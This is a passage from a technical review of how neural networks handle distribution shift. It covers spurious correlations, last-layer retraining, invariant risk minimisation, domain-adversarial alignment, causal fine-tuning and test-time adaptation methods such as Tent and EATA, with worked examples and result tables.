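An overparameterised model has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. Larger models usually have lower average error, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that they can have higher error on the worst group, meaning the group with the highest error. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, they trained models with a reweighted loss that counts each group equally, however few examples it has. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data had over 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had 26.6%, while every overparameterised model had at least 42.4%. Without reweighting,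 worst-group error was high at every model size.

Their explanation is that a large model can memorise individual examples, and that training favours solutions that memorise fewer of them. In the original running example, where shape predicts the label 75% of the time, a model that follows colour has to memorise the 150 of 1,000 source images it would otherwise misclassify, while a model that follows shape has to memorise 250. Training therefore favours following colour. Memorising the 150 exceptions brings the training error to zero but teaches the model nothing about new images of the same kind, so it still fails on the minority groups.

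Reweighting works for a small model because the model cannot memorise the minority images, and its errors on them now add more to the loss. A model that fits every example perfectly has almost no loss left to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues show that linear models trained until the loss approaches zero converge to the same max-margin classifier with or without reweighting.

Discarding data from the larger groups works better. In the running example, the two smaller groups have 75 images each, so balancing the groups leaves 300 images. Colour is wrong on 150 of them and shape on 75, so following shape requires less memorisation. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small reweighted network had about the same average error (11.3%) but a worst-group error of 25.6%.

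Increasing model size hurt performance on the worst group only under certain conditions. In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, larger models did better on that group when the groups were balanced or when the non-causal feature was noisy enough relative to the causal one.

### Causal features in the representation

Any of these mechanisms can lead a model to classify by the wrong feature even if it has also learned the right one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks on Waterbirds and then replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Training on grey backgrounds gave 95.5%, so the networks trained on the original backgrounds had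 learned to recognise birds almost as well as one trained without the spurious correlation.

Their method for using this information is deep feature reweighting, or last-layer retraining. It has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, then discard its last layer.
2. Take a small labelled set in which every group has the same number of examples, and compute the representation of each.
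3. Fit a new linear classifier to these representations, with a penalty that drops unhelpful entries.

In the running example, colour matches the label only half the time in a group-balanced set, so retraining lowers its weight from 1.73 to 0. The new classifier uses only shape, and worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 75%.

The next table shows Kirichenko and colleagues' results on four datasets. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the non-causal feature is the presence of words such as "never". The last column shows results for group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the worst group and needs group labels for all the training data.

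| Dataset | Ordinary training: worst group (average) | Last layer retrained: worst group (average) | Group DRO: worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% |

Group DRO changes the training of the whole network, but most of the benefit of it and other specialised methods seems to come from how the last layer weights the features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) tested this by retraining the last layer after each method. In its Waterbirds runs, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After retraining, it was 91.1% and 90%. Across six datasets, no specialised method beat ordinary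 training by more than one or two points once both had a new last layer.

Kirichenko and colleagues found exceptions when they repeated the digit-and-vehicle experiment and varied how often the digit matched the label. When it matched 95% or 99% of the time, a linear classifier could recover the vehicle from the representation almost as well as from that of a network trained on vehicles alone. At 100%, the setting Shah and colleagues used, it could not, so a few counterexamples in the training data can make a large difference to what a network learns. With an easier lower image (another digit or a piece of clothing), the causal feature was recoverable even at 100%, although the original network got every image in its worst group wrong.

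*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a worse case theoretically, in which a two-layer convolutional network quickly learns the spurious feature but its response to the causal feature hardly changes from its random initial value.

Retraining the last layer may also not be enough when the whole representation favours the wrong feature. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture when it conflicts with an object's outline. A standard network classified by outline in 21.4% of such conflicts, and in 34.0% after Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images with altered textures. A network trained only on those images classified by outline in 81.4%.

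Above all, the method needs labelled data in which the groups are balanced. Fitting a new last layer to ordinary source data would give colour its weight of 1.73 again. Someone has to know what the non-causal feature is, record it for enough examples, and find examples from the rare groups. None of this information is available in test-time adaptation, so an unlabelled method may not reach the retrained accuracies, which measure what the representation contains. Those accuracies also don't show that the causal and non-causal parts are easy to separate. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the background from the representation. Its worst-group accuracy was about 91%, so the background was as easy to recover as the bird.

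### Pretraining and model size

The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned about birds before training on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% worst-group accuracy from an ImageNet network by training only a new last layer. Training the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised this to 92.9%. For a larger network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes that include many of the same birds, the gain was only from 94% to 94.3%. Waterbirds is therefore poor evidence that networks learn causal features despite a spurious correlation, since most of the features were there beforehand. The digit-and-vehicle results are better evidence because those networks had no pretraining.

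Izmailov and colleagues also compared 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, with different architectures and pretraining. After last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy rose roughly linearly with average accuracy across models. Before retraining, the relation was much weaker. Many Waterbirds models had a worst-group accuracy near 20% regardless of their average accuracy, and the best CelebA models reached only 40% to 50%. Better pretraining improved the information in a model's representation more reliably than it improved the model's use of that information. Some strong models did well without retraining, such as a large convolutional network that reached 88.9% on Waterbirds.

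These comparisons appear to conflict with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that increasing model size hurts, but the experiments differ. Sagawa and colleagues widened one type of network, or added random features, under a reweighted loss. Izmailov and colleagues also changed the architecture and pretraining data, and mostly measured what a new last layer could recover.

These results come from image networks dating from 2022 or earlier and from BERT, a text model that is very small by current standards. They give a reason to expect better representations from larger-scale pretraining, but they do not measure reliance on non-causal features in today's large language models, vision-language models, or the reward models that score outputs during training.

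### Harmful spurious features in ImageNet

Researchers built spurious correlations into Waterbirds and Colored MNIST. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for unplanned ones. It calls a spurious feature harmful if the feature alone is enough to make a classifier predict a class when no object of that class is in the image. Using context to become more confident, as people also do, is not harmful in this sense.

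The search starts by splitting a class's logit into a sum of products, one for each entry of the representation. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these products vary most across the class's training images, and each direction makes its own contribution to the logit. For each class, a person reviewed ten of these directions by looking at the training images that activated each one most and an artificial image generated to activate it further. If these images consistently showed something other than the object, the person marked the direction as spurious. This review took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

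For example, a bird feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds, and partly visible in another 15%. Neuhaus and colleagues collected web photographs of feeders with no hummingbird, and four different ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". Some of the photographs showed bees on the feeder, and the classifiers still chose "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

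Ordinary test accuracy can completely miss a model's reliance on non-causal features. If the test set, like the training set, has feeders only in hummingbird photographs, a classifier that recognises feeders loses no accuracy. Worst-group accuracy can reveal the problem only if someone has already recorded which images contain feeders.

The count of 322 features does not measure how often they cause errors in use. The search depended on human judgement and on one network, chosen because its training against small adversarial changes makes the generated images interpretable. Because the search used only that network, it could have missed features that only other networks use. However, most of the features it found carried over to a wide range of other classifiers, which suggests that they come mainly from the training images.

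## Learning representations that exclude non-causal features

Retraining the last layer reduces the weight on colour but leaves colour in the representation. A more ambitious approach is to train the network to exclude colour from its representation. This requires information that a single labelled dataset doesn't provide, such as data from several environments, a record of the non-causal feature, or unlabelled inputs from the target.

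### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed together with Colored MNIST, uses the differences between environments. Suppose colour matches the label for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in another. Pooling them gives the 85% of the shape-and-colour example and hides the evidence that the association can change. IRM keeps the environments separate and looks for a representation for which one classifier is optimal in all of them. If g is the feature extractor, w the classifier on top of it and Rₑ the average loss in environment e, the objective is:

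minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ g), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w ∘ g) in every environment e

The next table gives the best log-odds weights for three representations of the example.

| Representation | Best weights, 80% environment | Best weights, 90% environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape only | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Colour only | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Shape and colour | 1.10 and 1.39 | 1.10 and 2.20 |

IRM requires a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Shape meets this requirement but colour does not, because an image with colour +1 has label +1 with probability 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single predicted probability is right in both. A representation that is the same for every image also meets it, but its loss is 0.69, compared with 0.56 for shape, so IRM selects shape.

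Giving more weight to one environment during ordinary training would not have this effect, because colour predicts the label better than shape does even in the 80% environment. Minimising the loss in the worst environment would not have this effect either, since, as Arjovsky and colleagues prove, it amounts to minimising some weighted average of the losses.

IRM needs training environments in which the spurious correlation differs. Two random halves of one dataset have the same association between colour and label, so comparing them can't show that colour is non-causal. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can make the halves differ, but it can also create new spurious correlations.

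### The practical penalty

The IRM objective is hard to optimise because it contains one optimisation inside another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1, in which the network outputs a logit f(x) directly and training minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here w is a single number that multiplies every logit, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the derivative is zero in an environment, making the model slightly more or less confident overall would not reduce its loss there.

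The source classifier from the running example, 1.10 s + 1.73 c, has a derivative of +0.058 in the 80% environment, where it is overconfident, and −0.058 in the 90% environment, where it is underconfident. The shape-only classifier has a derivative of zero in both. However, its total loss over the two environments is 0.42 higher, while the source classifier's squared derivatives add up to only 0.0067. The shape-only classifier therefore has a lower objective than the source classifier only if λ is above about 62.

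On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reached 66.9% test accuracy, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out, however, that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings partly by test accuracy. With random settings, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training, but the network that did best on the IRMv1 training objective had a higher test loss than a model that always outputs zero. Someone without labelled test data would have had no good way to pick the successful network.

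*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), which proposes an alternative to IRM, also got weak results from IRMv1. On one Colored MNIST task, IRMv1 had a test loss of 0.69 with each of two optimisation methods, compared with 1.44 for ordinary training and 0.58 for an ideal model. A model that gives both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. With one of these methods, the training loss was also 0.69, so IRMv1 had avoided the spurious correlation by learning nothing. The paper's own method had a test loss of 0.64 to 0.66.

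### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models. They assume that the label is a linear function of hidden causal variables plus independent noise, and that the input is a linear mixture of these variables and non-causal ones. Let d be the number of input dimensions and r the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent directions it keeps. If a classifier is invariant across more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments, it is invariant across all environments the model allows. With 100 input dimensions and a rank of 10, the guarantee requires more than 100 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove an equivalent result for nonlinear models.

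The guarantee applies to a classifier that is already invariant on the training environments and has a given rank, but it doesn't say which classifier IRM will choose. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answer this for a model in which each feature is the label times some average value, plus Gaussian noise. The averages are fixed for causal features and vary between environments for non-causal ones. With linear mixing and unlimited data, they prove that the best classifier using only causal features is the optimum of IRM if and only if there are more environments than non-causal features. (This excludes degenerate cases, such as two identical environments.)

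An example with invented numbers shows how IRM fails with too few environments. Suppose two non-causal features have averages of 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in another, each with a noise variance of 1. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has an average of 3 and a variance of 2 in both environments. The sum therefore meets IRM's requirement, and it predicts the label with 98% accuracy. If both averages change sign in the target, its accuracy falls to 2%. A third environment with averages of 2 and 2 would have ruled out the sum. Real images probably have far more non-causal features than a developer has environments.

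For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only causal features on inputs typical of the training environments and uses all features elsewhere. With 100 non-causal features, it can match the ideal classifier on all but about four in a million training examples, so its IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In a target environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong almost every time. The results also apply to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

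This proves that a bad classifier can score almost perfectly on the objective, but not that training would find it. The construction also requires environments that barely overlap, which lets the network in effect memorise where the training data lie.

### When the penalty misses a non-causal feature

IRMv1 can fail even when the original IRM objective would succeed, because its penalty accounts for only one kind of change to the classifier, rescaling all its outputs. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows this with a variant of the two-feature example. Shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and the label. In the table, "exact penalty" is the limit of IRMv1 as λ grows without bound, and a positive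 output means the classifier follows shape.

| Classifier | Output when shape and colour agree | Output when they conflict | Training losses | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM objective | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Exact penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The exact penalty leads to more reliance on colour than ordinary training does. In both training environments, the classifier's outputs are slightly too large when the features agree and too small when they conflict. These errors cancel in the derivative, so the penalty is zero. Correcting the two outputs separately would reduce the loss by different amounts in each environment, which is why the full objective rules out this classifier. Adding training environments doesn't help as long as colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in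 each.

However, all three classifiers follow shape, so they have 90% accuracy in every environment and differ only in confidence. The failure also depends on the percentages chosen. With the running example's percentages and cross-entropy loss, the shape-only classifier and one that always outputs zero are the only classifiers that treat the labels symmetrically and have zero penalty in both environments.

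With limited data, shape might match the label in 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% of the images in three samples, rather than exactly 75% in each. The exact penalty would then rule out every classifier except the one that always outputs zero. In practice, λ must therefore be large enough to discourage reliance on colour but small enough to tolerate sampling error, and there is no established way to choose it.

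### Comparisons with ordinary training

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. To compare methods fairly, they built DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. They found that ordinary training, when carefully implemented, was state of the art across the datasets.

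DomainBed is several years old, but a later comparison by Izmailov and colleagues also found that specialised methods had little advantage when the last layer was retrained. That study used labelled groups rather than environments, so it is only indirect evidence about IRM. These results don't contradict IRM's gain on Colored MNIST, where the colour association reverses by design.

### Aligning source and target representations

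A different approach uses unlabelled target inputs during training. If no classifier can tell from the representation whether an input came from the source or the target, then a classifier trained on the source might work on the target too. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) implement this with two classifiers on top of one feature extractor:

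1. The label classifier learns to predict the labels of source inputs, as in ordinary training.
2. The domain classifier, or adversary, learns to predict whether each input came from the source or the target.
3. A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier leaves the representation unchanged on the way forward, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The feature extractor therefore learns to make the domain classifier's task harder.

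If the training data record the non-causal feature, the adversary can predict that feature instead. In the running example, it should predict colour separately for each label, because hiding colour across all images would also penalise shape, as with counterfactual invariance.

In the running example, aligning the source and target leads the method to select colour, which gives errors of 15% in the source and 90% in the target. An adversary given both shape and colour can distinguish source from target, because the two features agree much more often in the source. Given only one feature, it can't do better than chance, because each value of each feature appears in half of the images in both. Shape alone and colour alone are therefore both perfectly aligned representations, and the method selects colour because it has the lower source error.

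Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, explain this kind of failure with an upper bound. The target error is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the source error
- the distance between the source and target distributions of the representation
- the average difference between the source and target probabilities of a label, given the representation

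For colour, the three terms are 0.15, 0 and 0.75, which add up to exactly the target error of 0.90. Adversarial training reduces only the first two, and measuring the third normally requires target labels.

Alignment can even make an easy problem impossible. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which one simple rule classifies both source and target perfectly. After a transformation that aligns them, every source input with label 1 coincides with a target input with label 0, and vice versa, so any classifier's source and target error rates sum to 100%.

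### When label proportions differ

If the class frequencies differ between source and target, perfect alignment makes some errors unavoidable, whichever representation the network learns. Zhao and colleagues prove this for two classes when the input determines the label. Let ε_S and ε_T be the source and target error rates, and let d_JS be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. (It is the square root of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, of the two distributions from their midpoint.) If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the distributions of the representation, then

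ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · [d_JS(labels) − d_JS(representations)]²

Suppose the Mount Sinai X-rays are the source and the NIH X-rays are the target. Their pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% give a label distance of 0.404. With perfect alignment, the representation distance is 0, so the source and target error rates must add up to at least ½ × 0.404², or about 8%.

A direct argument gives a much higher minimum. With perfect alignment, the classifier must diagnose pneumonia equally often at both hospitals. If it is always right at Mount Sinai, it diagnoses pneumonia in 34.2% of the NIH films, so it misclassifies at least 33% of all NIH films. More generally, the two error rates must add up to at least 33%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't necessarily the tightest. The bound is zero in the running example, where the class frequencies don't change, so it doesn't show that alignment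 will lead the classifier to use colour.

Zhao and colleagues also trained adversarial networks to transfer between three sets of digit images with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. This is consistent with the theory, but the datasets also differ in appearance, so the experiment doesn't establish that class frequencies caused the decline. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) nevertheless calls algorithms that align representations while keeping source error low "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

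### Causal fine-tuning of language models

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on labelled data for a particular task. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, try to separate causal and spurious information during fine-tuning with labelled data from a single environment. Their main example is a sentiment classifier trained on reviews that are mostly positive if they come from Amazon and mostly negative if they come from Yelp. The pretrained model takes the place of a second environment:

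1. Fine-tune one copy of the model and keep another frozen, so that every text has two representations.
2. Learn a vector C that is similar whichever representation it comes from. An extra term in the loss keeps C from being the same for every text. C is meant to contain the stable, causal information.
3. Compute a vector Φ from the model's first layer, which stays close to the individual words. Φ is meant to contain the cues that may change.
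4. Predict the label from C and Φ, but replace the text's own Φ with those of other texts in the same batch, and average the predictions.

If C were exactly shape and Φ exactly colour, the last step would solve the running example. For an image with shape +1, the source classifier gives label +1 a probability of 94% with one colour and 35% with the other. The average of the two is 65% whatever the image's real colour, so the prediction always matches the shape.

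Finding C is the difficult part. Yu and colleagues assume that the frozen and fine-tuned representations share only causal information, that the shift affects only the spurious part of the fine-tuned representation, and that Φ affects the label only through C. They also assume that the text may cause the label but not the reverse. They describe these assumptions as a guide for designing the method, not a literal account of language, and they don't claim that C is the true causal variable. If the pretrained model already has the same spurious association as the fine-tuning data, comparing the two representations won't reveal it. Yu and colleagues expect the method to behave like ordinary fine-tuning in that case, and it did when they used the same representation for both views.

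They tested the method with BERT on real Amazon and Yelp reviews to which they added artificial cues. One experiment linked common words such as "and" and "the" to the label, and the other added strings such as "amazon.xxx" to link the label to the source of the review. The cue matched the label 90% of the time in training. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on test sets where the cue matches the label at different rates. Weight averaging is a general technique that uses no causal assumptions and averages a model's parameters from several points in training.

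| Cue and its agreement with the label at test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight averaging | Causal fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common words (Amazon), 90% | 92.4 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| Common words (Amazon), 50% | 70.8 | 75.8 | 74.3 |
| Common words (Amazon), 10% | 49.3 | 59.8 | 56.4 |
| Source string, 90% | 91.4 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Source string, 50% | 64.8 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| Source string, 10% | 37.8 | 47.4 | 49.2 |

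Causal fine-tuning clearly improves on ordinary fine-tuning when the cue reverses, but its advantage over weight averaging is small or absent. In the common-word experiment, it beat weight averaging only when Yu and colleagues made the added cues four or eight times stronger, and then by at most about 1.3 points. The abstract of an earlier version, *Causal Fine-Tuning of Pre-trained Language Models for Robust Test Time Adaptation*, claims that the method "consistently outperforms state-of-the-art domain generalisation baselines", but the later results don't support such a broad claim.

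The method also doesn't remove all the spurious information. A classifier that used only C fell from 91.1 to 42.3 in the source-string experiment, so C still contained the cue. Even the full method scored 49.2 when the cue reversed, about chance for two equally common classes. With enough training data, causal and ordinary fine-tuning became indistinguishable on the task Yu and colleagues examined.

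Yu and colleagues chose artificial cues because hidden causes are hard to identify in real data. Their tests don't show whether the method works on naturally occurring correlations, on tasks other than sentiment, or on models much larger than BERT. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports better results than earlier methods on real fine-tuning tasks. Its method is meant to remove the correlation but keep the underlying factors in the model.

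## How unlabelled test data is used to adapt a model

Without labels, a test-time adaptation method can't measure accuracy, so it optimises a quantity it can compute from the inputs alone, such as the model's confidence in its predictions. This helps only if that quantity tends to improve when accuracy does, which depends on the kind of shift.

### Re-estimated normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the values inside the network on a common scale. For a value x in one channel (a feature that the network computes at every position of the image), the layer outputs

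γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and the network learned γ and β in training. A deployed network normally keeps the μ and σ of the source data. The simplest adaptation method recomputes μ and σ from the current test batch and changes nothing else.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on source X-rays, and a new scanner halves every value. An X-ray that used to give 0.8, one standard deviation above the mean, now gives 0.4. With the old statistics, the layer places it one standard deviation below the mean. With the new statistics, a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the layer places it one standard deviation above the mean again.

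The method assumes that the shift mostly changes each channel's mean and scale. In the shape-and-colour example, both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both the source and the target, so re-estimating the statistics would have no effect.

The batch also has to represent the target well. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the estimates go wrong if the batch is very small, mixes several kinds of damage, or consists mostly of one class. When one class dominates, the batch mean contains that class's features, so subtracting it removes some of the evidence for the class. Group normalisation and layer normalisation avoid these problems by computing statistics within each input, but that leaves no statistics to re-estimate from the batch.

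### Entropy minimisation

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

It is zero when one class has all the probability, and ln C when C classes share it equally. Tent, a method from 2021, lowers the entropy of predictions on test data:

1. Normalise the batch with its own statistics and compute the predictions.
2. Average H over the batch.
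3. Take one gradient step on γ and β in the normalisation layers, leaving all other parameters alone.
4. Keep the new values for the next batch.

Tent assumes that confident predictions are more often correct, and therefore that making the model more confident overall tends to make it more accurate.

The derivative of H with respect to the logit of class j is −pⱼ(ln pⱼ + H). If a model gives two classes 70% and 30%, the derivatives are −0.18 and +0.18, so a gradient step raises the leading logit and lowers the other. On a single image, Tent would therefore only strengthen the existing prediction. It can correct mistakes because all images share γ and β, so a change that makes the model more confident on clear images may also move an unclear one across the decision boundary.

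EATA, from 2022, is a more selective version of Tent. It skips images whose entropy is above a threshold, usually 0.4 · ln C for C classes, and images whose predictions are too similar to earlier ones. It also penalises changes to parameters that matter for the source data. Estimating which parameters matter requires some source images, so EATA departs slightly from the usual definition of test-time adaptation.

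### A self-supervised side task

Test-time training, which Yu Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a second task whose answers are free. The usual choice is to rotate an image by a multiple of 90 degrees and have the network predict the rotation. The network has shared early layers θ_b, a classification branch θ_c and a rotation branch θ_s. Training on source data minimises

L_class(x, y; θ_b, θ_c) + L_rotation(x; θ_b, θ_s)

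At test time, the method rotates the new image, updates θ_b to reduce the rotation loss, and then classifies the image with the updated θ_b and the original θ_c.

This helps if improving at rotation also improves classification. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the classification and rotation losses with respect to the shared parameters. A small gradient step of size η on the rotation loss changes the classification loss by about −η g_c · g_r, so g_c · g_r must be positive for the classification loss to fall. When it is, and K bounds how quickly the gradient of the classification loss can change, any step size below 2(g_c · g_r) / (K‖g_r‖²) is guaranteed to lower that loss.

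Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for convex losses with bounded gradients, which deep networks don't have. Checking the condition on an image requires its label, so in practice it remains an assumption. The assumption is plausible for photographs of animals, because a network needs to recognise the head and legs to tell which way up the animal is, but less plausible for patches of lymph-node tissue, which have no right way up.

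Unlike Tent, test-time training changes how developers train the original model, so it doesn't work with a network already trained in the ordinary way.

### Agreement across augmented copies

MEMO, from 2022, adapts to one image at a time. It makes many altered copies of the image, averages the predicted probabilities over the copies, and takes a gradient step on all the network's parameters to lower the entropy of the average:

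H(p̄), where p̄ = (1/B) Σ_b p(copy b)

It then classifies the original image and resets the network. The average prediction has low entropy only if the individual predictions are confident and agree. For example, if the network gives one copy a 90% probability of label +1 and another a 90% probability of label −1, each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is 50% for each label and has the maximum entropy of 0.69.

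MEMO assumes that the alterations don't change the correct label and that the class most copies favour is usually right.

### Pseudo-labels and information maximisation

SHOT, from 2020, works on a stored target set instead of a stream. It freezes the final layer and trains the feature extractor, so that target representations move towards the class prototypes from the source. Its main objective is to minimise

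(average of H(p) over the target inputs) − H(p̄)

where p̄ is the average prediction over the target set. The first term rewards confident predictions. The second rewards predicting all the classes about equally often, and the combination is called information maximisation. A two-class model that confidently gives every input the same label scores 0, while one that confidently gives half the inputs each label scores −0.69, which is better.

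SHOT adds a loss on pseudo-labels. It averages the target representations for each class, weighting each input by its predicted probability for that class, and gives every input the label of the nearest average. It then trains the model on these labels and repeats the process. This uses clusters in the target data, so it assumes that they match the classes.

The term H(p̄) also assumes that classes are about equally common. Only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays show pneumonia, but the term would favour a network that diagnosed it in half of them.

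### Adjusted prototypes and outputs

Some methods need no gradients at all. T3A, from 2021, changes only the class prototypes:

1. Start a list for each class that contains its original prototype, scaled to length 1.
2. Add each new input's representation, also scaled to length 1, to the list of the class that the model predicts.
3. Keep only the entries with the lowest entropy.
4. Use the average of each list as the new prototype.

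T3A assumes that confident predictions are accurate enough for these averages to show where each class now lies. It can't restore information that the representation has lost.

LAME, from 2022, leaves the whole network unchanged and adjusts the predictions for a batch so that similar inputs get similar labels. Let pᵢₖ be the original probability of class k for input i, and let wᵢⱼ measure how similar the representations of inputs i and j are. LAME starts with q equal to p and repeats the update

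qᵢₖ ∝ pᵢₖ · exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼₖ)

rescaling the probabilities for each input to sum to one. For example, if an input has a 45% probability of label +1, and its only close neighbour has 95% with a similarity of 1, one update raises the 45% to 67%.

One approach assumes that inputs with similar representations share a label. It works best when a batch contains many images of the same class, whereas re-estimating normalisation statistics works poorly on such batches.

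### Results on corrupted images

These signals can work well on damaged images. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) compared several methods on ImageNet-C at the highest of its five severity levels, using a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with batch normalisation. The running times in the table come from Niu and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50 with group normalisation.

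| Method | Average accuracy | Seconds for 50,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 18.0% | – |
| MEMO | 23.9% | 55,980 |
| Tent | 43.1% | 110 |
| EATA | 47.8% | 114 |

MEMO takes over 15 hours because it uses 64 altered copies of each image. Test-time training, with 20 copies, took an hour. Tent improved accuracy on all 15 kinds of damage. The largest gain was on images that had been stretched and warped, from 16.9% to 54.8%, and the smallest was on images that were too bright, from 58.9% to 67.4%. (On Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, however, Tent, MEMO and EATA all lowered worst-group accuracy.)

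Much of Tent's benefit may come from its first step, which updates the normalisation statistics. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared this step alone with full Tent on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 kinds of damage to the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They tested one network on every kind of damage at every severity, 75 conditions in all, with 200 images per batch. Updating the statistics alone raised average accuracy by 12.17 percentage points, and full Tent raised it by 13.29.

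Each method did worse than no adaptation in a few conditions, six for Tent and seven for each of the others. These were mild changes to brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small. At the mildest brightness level, Tent lowered accuracy by 1.14 points and updating the statistics alone lowered it by 0.79. In the hardest condition, Tent raised accuracy from 27.08% to 66.96%.

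In the same study, EATA gained 12.25 points, differing from new statistics alone by an average of only 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to EATA's filtering, which can leave it with little to learn from. The cause is probably a setting in their reimplementation, which skips an image if the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and a running average of earlier ones is above 0.05. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.) With ten equally common classes, the running average is close to uniform, and any prediction has a similarity of at least 1/√10, or 0.32, to a uniform one. Nearly every image after the first batch would therefore be skipped. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the minimum is only 0.03, so images with confident predictions can be kept.

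The study also found no collapse in a run of 256 batches without a reset, but it tested only one network on one dataset, and its batches contained many images with the same kind of damage.

### Collapse

Tent can fail badly under less favourable conditions. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* also reported in 2024 that, when images arrived one at a time, Tent lowered the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 with group normalisation on ImageNet-C from 30.6% to 24.7%. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 52.6% on pixelated images, but fell from 33.6% to 2.0% on foggy images and from 18.0% to 3.1% on images with Gaussian noise.

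Niu and colleagues later got an average of 21.5% in the same setting. With batch normalisation and single images, they measured 0.1% accuracy for both Tent and EATA, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

When a model collapses, it gives almost every input the same label. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving predictions: making all the logits larger and favouring one dominant class.

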